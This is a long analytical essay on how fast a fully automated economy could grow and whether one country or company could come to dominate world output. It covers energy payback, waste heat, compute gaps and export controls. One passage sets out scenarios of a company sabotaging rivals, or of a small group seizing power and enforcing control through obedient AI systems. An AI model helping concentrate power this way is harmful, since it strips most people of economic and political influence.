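Doublings in four to eight months would also require plentiful energy. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from an economy that no longer supplies what human workers need, which can grow at a maximum rate of 1.15 a year. Replacing its fossil fuels with electricity from today's large solar farms lowers that rate to 0.48. A solar farm and everything needed to build it take almost 1.6 years to pay back, so an economy that relied on such farms could not grow faster than about 0.64 a year, however good its other industries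 were. The estimate of four to eight months therefore applies only while the economy can burn fossil fuels, or after clean power has become much cheaper to build.

### Chips, batteries and substitutes for oil

Some readers of the series suspect that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because chip plants are unusually complex and their equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder (posting as djbinder) replies that chips account for a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy, and that the industry could make up for long delivery times by producing more. He acknowledges that he hasn't studied the question in detail, and that figures for a broader industry may hide a bottleneck in chipmaking.

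The reply is more convincing for an economy that already has the right proportions than for the years of transition. AI companies have already taken up about half of the world's capacity for making memory chips, even though nearly all other work still depends on people. An input-output table also can't show whether an industry with a few highly specialised suppliers could double as easily as one that pours concrete. Binder adds that if the machines needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, growth could slow considerably, at least until engineers made the AI systems more efficient.

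Critics also point out, and Binder agrees, that four hours of battery storage is not nearly enough for an economy that runs on solar power. At costs projected for 2030, even those four hours lower the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.45, and enough storage to get through long nights and cloudy weeks would presumably lower it further. Nuclear power avoids most of this problem, and its growth rate of 0.50 is probably the better guide to an electrified economy with present technology.

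The first part of the series states that oil reserves could never support an economy ten times as large. Binder has since explained that this applies only to present production methods. Companies already make liquid fuel from coal and natural gas on a commercial scale, and electric motors can replace many engines. The shortage of oil would therefore slow growth and make it more expensive, but it would not limit the size of the economy.

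### Buyers, human tasks and regulation

Limited demand might lead owners to stop expanding, but it doesn't affect how fast industry could expand if they wanted it to. People have only so many uses for cars and washing machines, so demand might not keep up with output that doubled every year. Binder answers that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that level in less than four years. After that, further growth would have to come from new kinds of goods or from rivalry between companies or countries.

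Binder argues that tasks only people can do would delay growth without preventing it. If one task in twenty still required people, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. Binder expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

A twentyfold increase is a little over four doublings, so at these speeds labour would become scarce again within a few years. The shortage would come sooner if the released workers needed years of training for the remaining task, such as repairing chip-making equipment.

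The accounts only partly reflect how regulation could slow growth. The 2017 tables include what companies spent on complying with the rules of the time, so Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder from July 2026, describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. But the construction times in the third part of the series assume that permits take no time. Governments could also ban automated factories, or refuse them land and power.

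Binder thinks such restraint would not last, because any state or country that allowed the factories would become far richer than its neighbours within a few years. This seems plausible if rules vary from place to place, but it is less certain if a few large powers agreed on a restriction, since they could withhold chips and robots from everyone else, at least until others learned to make their own.

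Vasco Grilo, who shared Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder on an online forum, comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables record what factories, mines and power stations produced with people working in them, not when, if ever, machines could do the same work. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but argues that they would be right about the limits of the technology rather than about economics.

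The assumption of fixed technology has the opposite weakness. Binder expects it to fail within a few doublings, because by then far more AI minds than human ones would be available to improve how things are made. Input-output tables describe only the machines that people have already built, so we can't use them to estimate how far such improvements could go.

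## Physical and biological limits

A fully automated version of American industry using today's machines might double in about a year, while some bacteria double within hours. Physical constraints also limit how large an economy can become, and therefore how many times its output could double.

### Bacteria, flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate how fast machines could multiply at the limit of technology by comparing them with organisms. Bacteria are too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions their numbers can double in days. At 29°C a fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to a hundred eggs a day. Rats are stronger and more intelligent, and their numbers can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

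Small things reproduce faster partly because they have more surface for their size. A cube with sides of length L has a surface area of 6L² and a volume of L³, so it has 6/L of surface per unit of volume. If cubes absorb material through their surfaces, one a tenth as wide collects enough for a copy in a tenth of the time. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the fastest-reproducing machines to be tiny ones that assemble things on the scale of atoms. Nobody yet knows how to build such machines.

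To reproduce as fast as even a rat, an industrial system would have to process its own weight in materials within weeks. Its machines would have to make every part of one another from materials common almost everywhere. They would also have to stop copying themselves on command and build something useful. Fruit flies couldn't be redirected in this way because nobody can program a fly's brain.

Rats also have an advantage over factories because they eat food that plants have already made, while industry has to mine its own ores and generate its own power. On the other hand, evolution favoured survival rather than multiplying as fast as physics permits, so machines might do better. The comparison is good evidence that complex things can double within weeks, but weak evidence that engineers could make an industrial economy do so.

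### Energy payback

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If payback takes T years and an economy spends a fraction f of its energy on building more power sources, its energy supply can grow at a rate of at most f/T per year, ignoring wear and construction delays. With a payback time of one year, the energy supply would double in about eight months if the economy spent all its energy this way, and in about seven years if it spent a tenth.

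Solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026). An earlier edition (Fraunhofer ISE, 2025) gives 0.9 years in southern Europe and 1.1 years in northern Europe. Manufacturers cut the silicon in a panel from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024, and the time needed to recover the energy has fallen by 15.7 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. If that continued, ten more doublings would bring it down to a little over two months. By then, solar panels would produce more than ten times as much energy as the world now uses.

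These figures somewhat understate how long solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them. Fraunhofer ISE counts each unit of solar electricity as almost three units of fuel, because power stations lose about 65 percent of the energy in their fuel. An economy that no longer used fossil fuels would have no such losses to avoid. If it had to replace all the fuel burnt in making panels with the same amount of electricity, the panels would take almost three times as long to generate that energy. Binder's estimate of almost 1.6 years for a solar farm differs because it includes the machinery needed to build the farm.

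Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, shows that payback can take less than a year. It collects sunlight and copies itself, and one strain of the species *Wolffia microscopica* doubles in 29.3 hours. But duckweed is soft and very light, while a square metre of solar panel weighs 11.6 kilograms, two thirds of it glass, and has to withstand about twenty years of weather. Thinner, less durable panels might have a shorter payback time. An economy also needs materials that duckweed doesn't make, such as steel and copper.

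### How quickly growth could speed up

An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as an industry makes more of it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 26.7 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, according to Philipps and Warmuth, so it halves after a little more than two doublings. Davidson and Hadshar collected similar figures for other industries:

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
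|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |

If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the number of robots grows twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Suppose the number of robots doubles once a year at first, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. After eighteen doublings, which take just under six years, the number of robots would be doubling in less than a week.

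Davidson and Hadshar also checked whether the earth could support enough robots for growth to become this fast. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If each used as much power as a human body, 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the earth could run about 100 trillion of them, which allows thirty doublings. By then the doubling time would have fallen from a year to about nine hours, or to about six days if growth sped up only once every five doublings.

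This calculation probably overstates the room for growth, because it starts from a tiny number of humanoid robots. The initial one-year doubling time applies to a whole industrial system, including mines and power stations, and that system is already large. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, which is fewer than twelve doublings. If all of industry had to grow together, its doubling time would fall only to between three and four weeks, or to about ten weeks on the slower assumption.

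Falling costs are also an unreliable guide to how fast an automated industry could reproduce. Companies have lowered costs partly by replacing workers with machines, which is why the maximum growth rate Binder finds for American industry has fallen since 1947. Solar payback time is better evidence because it measures energy instead of money. It halves after about four doublings, which is within Davidson and Hadshar's range.

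### How many doublings before the earth overheats

American energy use has grown by about 2.9 percent a year since 1650, according to the physicist Tom Murphy's post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011). His *Limits to economic growth* assumes 2.3 percent, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate, in just over 400 years people would need more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the earth, and in about 1,300 years more than the sun's entire output.

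Heat would become a problem sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, and the earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. In a simple model,

absorbed sunlight + waste heat = kT⁴

where T is the temperature of the earth's surface above absolute zero and k depends on the atmosphere. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that waste heat now averages only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases people have added. They cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity.

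A warmer atmosphere also traps more heat, which the simple model leaves out. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, cite climate models in which 10 to 21 percent more sunlight would start a runaway greenhouse effect and make the earth uninhabitable. The table shows how much energy use could grow before waste heat had each of these effects, if it stayed in proportion to energy use:

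| Effect of waste heat | Watts per square metre | Doublings from today | Years at 2.3 percent growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals today's greenhouse warming | 2.7 | 6 | 180 | 6 |
| Warms the earth by 6°C in the simple model | 20 | 9 | 270 | 9 |
| Starts a runaway greenhouse effect | 24 to 50 | 9 to 10 | 280 to 310 | 9 to 10 |
| Brings the surface to 100°C in Murphy's model | 520 | 14 | 410 | 14 |

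Waste heat therefore does not prevent energy use from doubling every year, but it would make such growth very dangerous within a decade. By then, the economy would use about 500 times as much energy as it does today.

Solar power and better efficiency would delay the problem by only a few doublings. Solar power adds less heat than fuel because the earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's best case, it adds about 30 percent as much heat as fuel, which allows fewer than two extra doublings. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) puts the efficiency of fuel-burning and nuclear power stations at 30 to 40 percent, so even perfect ones would allow fewer than two more doublings. Moving industry into space, however, would avoid the limit altogether.

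### Limits on computing and on value per atom

The physical limits on computing are much further away. The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes a one-kilogram computer that uses all its energy for calculation. It would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second at a temperature of about a billion degrees. Vinding quotes Lloyd's estimate that computers would take 250 years to reach this limit if their performance kept doubling every two years. If it doubled every year, it would take about half as long.

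In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculate that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power at the historical pace for more than 600 years. The limit arises because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which leaves much of it permanently out of reach, even to a civilisation that spreads at the speed of light.

Physics also limits how quickly computing could speed up. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, studied schemes that use the slowing of time by gravity and motion to let a computer get more done while its user waits. They find that the highest energy the equipment can withstand limits how fast the computer's advantage can grow. Even at one electronvolt, less than the energy of a particle of visible light, the advantage could in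 principle multiply by 2.7 about 10¹⁵ times a second, a rate no economy could come near.

Hanson's argument about the number of atoms in the galaxy applies to the value of output, however the economy produces it. Vinding adds that after three thousand years at today's growth rate, each atom would have to support one person at today's standard of living. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that point in about two centuries. No law of physics fixes how much value people can get from an atom, but Hanson's figures make endless growth very hard to believe.

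### Growth without more energy

Economists often reply to Murphy that GDP measures value, which can rise while energy use stays flat. Murphy answers that if energy and materials stopped growing when they made up half the economy, and total output kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, their share of output would fall to 5 percent after a century and 0.5 percent after two. Food and energy would then be almost free. Murphy considers this absurd, because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

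The economist Noah Smith replies on the blog Noahpinion that air is also essential and limited in supply, yet it is free and nobody tries to buy it all. The analogy is weak because there is far more air than people want to breathe, while people in Murphy's example would want more energy than they could get. But Smith is right that an essential good can be cheap. He also points out that people might come to value virtual goods that take little energy to produce, and that economists' forecasts don't depend on growth lasting for centuries.

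Abbot and Malani measure how much growth has come from using energy more productively. From 1965 to 2020, world population grew by 1.54 percent a year and output per person by 1.73 percent, while output per unit of energy rose by 1.2 percent. Energy use therefore grew by about 2.07 percent a year. If energy productivity kept improving at this rate and population stayed constant, output per person could grow by 1.2 percent a year without any increase in energy use.

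One model estimates how long the world could keep up its past economic growth if energy had to make up for any shortfall in technology. The answer depends heavily on how quickly ideas become harder to find (β). The world would reach the waste heat limit in less than a century with β at 2.5, but would never reach it with β at 0.9.

This model can't settle the dispute, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs to 1, which lets better technology raise output forever on a fixed supply of energy. If the true elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of energy would eventually limit output. Abbot and Malani find that industry has changed its mix of materials a great deal. Relative to energy, its use of aluminium has grown by 2.25 percent a year since 1960, and its use of land has fallen by 1.83 percent a year. But replacing one material with another is easier than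 doing without energy.

The dispute matters more for the distant future than for the maximum speed of growth. At 1.2 percent a year, output takes 58 years to double. To double output every year without using more energy, an economy would have to halve the energy it uses per unit of output every year, and no recorded improvement has come close to that rate.

### The thermodynamic objection to AI-driven growth

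Some critics argue that thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, rules out explosive growth. They cite the law that entropy, a measure of disorder, increases whenever people use energy. Kümmel (2024), in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, warns that efforts to make the economy sustainable will fail if they ignore this law. According to *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics*, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen described production in 1971 as turning useful energy and materials into irrevocable waste.

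Georgescu-Roegen also recognised that the sun constantly supplies the earth with new energy. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts sunlight at about 120,000 terawatts and the heat people release at about 23 terawatts. Entropy therefore limits how large the economy can become, but the economy can still grow a great deal before it reaches that limit.

In Technosphere's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, Carsten Herrmann-Pillath applies the objection to AI. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, and real computers always need more. Herrmann-Pillath thinks large language models are especially wasteful, and expects people to use them more if they become more efficient. AI might not be able to solve the problem, because the most efficient design is probably impossible to compute.

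Herrmann-Pillath gives no estimate of how close computers are to the limit, and the available figures suggest they are far from it. Davidson and colleagues calculate that chips could perform about three million times as many operations per unit of energy before reaching it, and about 200 times as many with current kinds of chip. AI chips use only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, so their share could grow perhaps a hundredfold. Together, a 200-fold gain in efficiency and a hundredfold increase in electricity would allow 20,000 times as much AI computing without any new power stations. Engineers can also design better chips without finding the best possible one.

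Herrmann-Pillath's other argument is stronger. If AI led companies to replace products such as smartphones at an ever faster rate, the economy would use more materials and energy, however efficient its computers were. For this reason, an economy could not keep doubling its physical output every year for long. But if its energy use grew at the same pace, output could still double about six times before waste heat warmed the earth as much as greenhouse gases do now.

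## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest

A country or company's share of world output rises only while its output grows faster than the combined output of the rest of the world. If every country's output doubled every year, each country would keep the share it started with. How much one actor could increase its share depends on how much faster than the rest it could grow, and for how long.

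### How fast a share can rise

Suppose an actor produces a share s of world output and its yearly growth rate exceeds everyone else's by d. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's then grows exponentially at rate d, and it produces half of all output after

T = ln((1 - s)/s) / d

years. The United States makes about a quarter of world output, or a third as much as everyone else together, so it would have to triple that ratio. With a lead of 7 percentage points a year, roughly what the fastest catch-up economies had over the frontier, this would take about 16 years. An actor that started with 1 percent would need 66 years. The table gives the years needed to reach half of world output:

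| Starting share | Lead of 1 point | Lead of 7 points | Lead of 30 points | One extra doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 110 | 16 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 percent | 220 | 31 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 percent | 460 | 66 | 15 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 percent | 691 | 99 | 23 | 10 |

Getting from half to 90 percent takes as long as getting from 10 percent to half.

A ceiling on growth also limits how much faster one economy can grow than the rest. If nobody can grow faster than 10 percent a year and the rest of the world grows at 3 percent, the leader's growth rate can be at most 7 percentage points higher. Once the others reach the ceiling too, that lead disappears and shares of world output stop changing. Countries that grew about 7 points faster than the rest were catching up, so their growth lead shrank as they approached the frontier. Britain's growth lead during the Industrial Revolution was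 only about one point, though it lasted for generations.

### Companies inside a larger economy

Ramez Naam, the software engineer who used Intel as an example of a company that improves itself, observed in 2010 that Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were all still growing, but by a smaller percentage each year (quoted in Vinding). He argues that growth sets off feedback that slows it down as well as feedback that speeds it up, and that large companies usually grow more slowly than small ones. He adds that groups of people working together with computers are already a superhuman intelligence, and that they have advanced technology for decades without any sudden explosion.

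Vinding imagines a million times as many agents suddenly starting to write better software. They would soon run short of something else, such as hardware or energy. To get more of it, they would have to improve the industries that supply it, and those industries have suppliers of their own. They would end up having to advance the whole economy, which everyone else is already working on.

The shortage of memory chips fits this argument, because AI companies with plenty of money still can't get all the memory they want. Google's slowdown is weaker evidence. Google and all its suppliers had to hire people to grow, so its history mainly shows how companies behave under the labour limit. A company whose machines could do every kind of work might buy or build its own mines, power stations and factories. It would then be a small economy, and it could grow no faster than such an economy can reproduce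 itself, which means doubling about once a year with today's methods.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Hanson made a related case in a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both thought machines could make growth much faster, but they disagreed about whether one team could improve its AI mostly by itself and keep the gains, or would depend on ideas and products from thousands of others. Hanson argued that a capable mind consists largely of useful knowledge that many people build up gradually, so teams that trade with one another should improve faster than a team that works alone. He also argued that the leaders of each great acceleration in growth had kept less of the gain than those of the one before. For example, early modern humans replaced nearly all their rivals, whereas other countries copied British industry within decades.

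Yudkowsky answered that all earlier feedback had run through the human brain, whose design stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite its own program would improve its own ability to make further improvements. He pointed out that fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had let one species outpace all the others, without trading with chimpanzees. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily share what they had learned.

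In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one AI project could outpace the rest depends on how its lead over the next competitor compares with the time it needs to go from human level to far beyond it. In past races to develop an important technology, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the AI transition took ten years, several projects would probably go through it together, but if it took a week, the first would probably finish before the second began. Bostrom adds that a project run by AI systems with a single goal might avoid some of the ways human organisations lose their secrets, such as employees leaving for a rival.

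Later developments support each side on a different point. A few general training methods have produced systems that are good at a wide range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the best systems need huge data centres filled with other companies' chips, and several developers are within months of one another, which fits Hanson's argument.

### Head starts and saving

Bostrom's point about timing has a simple form if two actors follow the same path and one starts later. Once both have reached the same steady growth rate, the leader is larger by a factor of

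2^(delay / doubling time)

and stays larger by that factor. Binder gives the example of a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year, which means four times the production. These are the ratios for other delays and speeds:

| Doubling time | 3 months behind | 9 months behind | 2 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years (2 percent growth) | 1.005 | 1.015 | 1.04 |
| 7 years (10 percent growth) | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
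| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 512 | 17 million |

A two-year head start hardly matters at today's growth rates, but it could decide a war if economies doubled every year, because, as Binder notes, military power still depends on industrial capacity. An automated economy would need no workers to make its weapons and fewer soldiers to use them, so a small state with automated industry could have far more firepower than a populous state without it.

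The largest figure in the table is impossible on Earth because sunlight could support fewer than twelve doublings of the economy's energy supply. A leader that doubled every month would reach that limit within a year, and a follower two years behind would eventually catch up.

Under full automation, a higher investment rate raises growth permanently, so a country that saves more can outgrow others even without a head start. Suppose two countries of equal size could each double their output in a year by reinvesting all of it. If one does this and the other reinvests only half, doubling every two years, the first will be twice as large as the second after two years and 32 times as large after ten. By the share formula, a country with a quarter of world output that reinvested everything would reach half of world output in a little over three years if everyone else reinvested half of theirs.

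A common ceiling on growth therefore keeps shares of the economy fixed only if everyone grows at that maximum rate. Binder expects competition to push saving up everywhere, and if all countries reinvested at the same rate, none would gain on the others.

### From a lead to most of the world's output

Tom Davidson argues in an August 2025 essay for Forethought, which he describes as speculative, that the leading country would eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output if growth kept accelerating after full automation and nothing else interfered. Accelerating growth widens the gap between a larger country and a smaller one on the same path. For the leader to reach that share, output would at some point have to double every couple of years or faster.

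Trade is the first obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest. Countries that trade freely share in one another's growth, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries, they could still trade among themselves and grow faster. In the hyperbolic model, the American share would fall to 17 percent by the time the rest of the world had doubled its output. An actor therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else in this way.

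Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. He estimates that a gain like Britain's during industrialisation would raise the American share to about 70 percent, but his figure for Britain's gain holds only if we count from 1500. A gain like Britain's from 1700 to 1870 would bring the United States only just past half. A bloc would have an easier start, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced systems required a huge industrial build-out.

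How far a bloc could pull ahead depends on the ceiling on growth rates. Suppose a bloc with 60 percent of world output starts out doubling its output once a year, and the other 40 percent follows the same hyperbolic growth equation. The smaller bloc then reaches each level of output about nine months after the larger one. If neither can grow faster than one doubling a year, the larger bloc ends up with about 62 percent of world output. If the ceiling is one doubling a month, it ends up about 400 times as large as the smaller one.

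### The cost of leaving world trade

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson's main example is advanced chips, which are made in many steps across different countries. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has learned over decades. Davidson imagines that a sudden break would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and still be on course to outgrow the rest.

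Such a loss would be a catastrophe today. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would need 55 years to make up for it. One that doubled every year would need about 19 months, and one that doubled every month would need less than two months. Davidson therefore thinks a leader might accept the loss. The leader might also avoid most of the loss by reducing trade gradually, or by threatening a break to negotiate terms that let it keep growing faster than its partners.

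This reasoning assumes that a break would hurt everyone equally. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its production and the others lost one third, its share would fall to 43 percent, and the others could outgrow it. The result would depend largely on which side had the suppliers that take longest to replace.

By excluding others, a bloc would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. Imagine a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could exclude the other 49 and outgrow them, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a bloc could avoid this problem if a shared ideology held it together, or if it were a single country whose government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

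### Copying the leader

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection, because followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson also thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it, with a chart showing that its performance improved when it used more computing power to answer. Anyone who can buy access to a model can train another one on its answers, a method called distillation. Rivals can also take chips and robots apart, and spy on or hack the companies that design them.

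To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. That would lower the country's output but raise its future share of world output. American companies compete with one another and would resist such a policy, and many Americans would object to making other democracies poorer. Davidson thinks the policy might still be adopted if a small group that had seized power used obedient AI systems to enforce the restrictions, or if a group of allies extended today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

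Even a large lead in AI might not move industry to the leader's territory, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to make robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the advice, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. An AI company with a monopoly could take most of it instead, and might use the money to buy factories around the world. In that case the leader would own most of the world's productive capacity, even though most of it would be abroad.

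Davidson concludes that a leading country, or a bloc around it, could probably outgrow the rest if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure whether any would make that effort. His objections are stronger against a single country than against a bloc, which has more of its own suppliers and fewer outsiders to keep its secrets from.

### Resources beyond the earth

If there are limits to how good technology can become, whoever was ahead would reach them first and slow down, and the others would eventually catch up. Davidson argues that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Almost all of the sun's energy misses the earth, so whoever controlled most of it would have far more energy than everyone on earth combined.

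Access to space resources would not necessarily make a leading country dominant. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the solar system. Its share would grow only if the first to arrive could take everything, and Davidson leaves that question open. Other countries would also have a strong reason to interfere if they expected to lose all influence.

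*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a race for such resources among the challenges countries should prepare for before AI becomes highly capable, and recommends early work on the law of property claims in space. It also recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. These measures would protect what Davidson calls diffusion, making it harder for any one actor to outgrow the rest.

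### One company against the world

A company would start from a much smaller share of world output than a country. Todd counted $100 billion of combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about 0.1 percent of world output. Even if an actor of that size doubled its output one more time each year than everyone else, it would need about ten years to reach half of the total.

Davidson describes how one company might outgrow the rest faster. The company would first gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research. It could then use its better software to outbid everyone else for chips, lobby for rules that favour it, or sabotage its rivals. It would then control almost all of the world's mental work, adjusted for quality, but would still need machines and factories to produce anything physical.

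The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so a company with the leading AI can't simply buy more than half of it. Davidson generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Even at Binder's most optimistic rate for known production methods, one doubling every four months, it would have less than $5 trillion.

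In the original essay, Davidson thought monthly doublings were unlikely soon after AI reached human level, because he expected doublings to take about a year at that stage. He considered it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world. He revised this view in a later note. He now thinks the relevant AI is the much more capable kind that would exist after AI had rapidly improved its own software, and that such AI makes sufficiently fast doublings more plausible.

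The revision makes the case depend on technology that nobody has yet designed. It doesn't change how much the company would need to do in nine months, or what it would start with. The company's first trillion dollars of capital would probably consist largely of data centres, which can't make steel or machine tools. A government would also have an obvious reason to step in, since the same factories could make weapons. On the other hand, a company can coordinate its decisions better than a country can, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals.

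### How quickly AI spreads today

The spread of AI models gives some evidence on how long a leader can keep its technology to itself. Many developers publish models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best of these developers are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models were similarly far behind at release, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

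Other measures give somewhat longer delays:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete.
- In cybersecurity, the delay is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
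- *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private tests.

The difference between public and private test scores suggests that some open models look better than they are, possibly because their developers trained them on material that resembles the public questions. Raschka notes that companies may also have private models that reached these scores earlier. The most advanced developers' lead over everyone else could therefore be closer to a year than to three months. If output doubles once a year, a one-year lead would still make the leader at most twice as large. That lead would be enough to outgrow the world only if output could double every month or two.

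Computing power spreads much more slowly than models do. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much power the chips inside could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the one in Inner Mongolia, and they expect the Inner Mongolia site to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

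Comparisons of whole countries show a gap of similar size. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American computing capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at about nine times. The gap in new chips is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling would not easily close this gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

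Parrack argues that America's real advantage is computing power, and that a lead of a few months in research means little if rivals can steal or distil the models. If America and China had equally good AI, the one with nine times the computing power could run about nine times as many AI workers. Its research would speed up by less than that, because adding researchers doesn't speed up research in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast.

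A ninefold lead in computing would matter most in the first years of automation, when computing for machine workers was scarce. It would not amount to a ninefold lead in productive capacity, since computing is only a small part of the cost of growth in Binder's fully automated economy. The gap also equals only about two years of growth in American AI computing at its recent pace. A country behind in chips but ahead in heavy industry might eventually grow as fast, if it could make or buy enough computing to run its machines.

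The United States is now trying to slow diffusion. In November 2026 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting the chips in other countries (BIS 2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide significant computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

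American AI companies have tried to block distillation as well. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a report by The Information that Anthropic and OpenAI have policed it much more aggressively since September, for example by giving weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The same report describes Chinese developers' reliance on foreign technology. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China and used them to train Kimi K3. In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the American lead of three to six months could grow to nine if distillation became impossible.

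If they are right, even a determined effort to stop copying might add only three to six months to the lead. At one doubling a year, a nine-month lead would make the leader 1.7 times as large as a follower on the same path, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times now. But the DeepSeek estimate covers only distillation, and losing rented chips could widen the gap further. Existing data centres have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain licences under the new rule, so its full effect on Chinese models is not yet visible.
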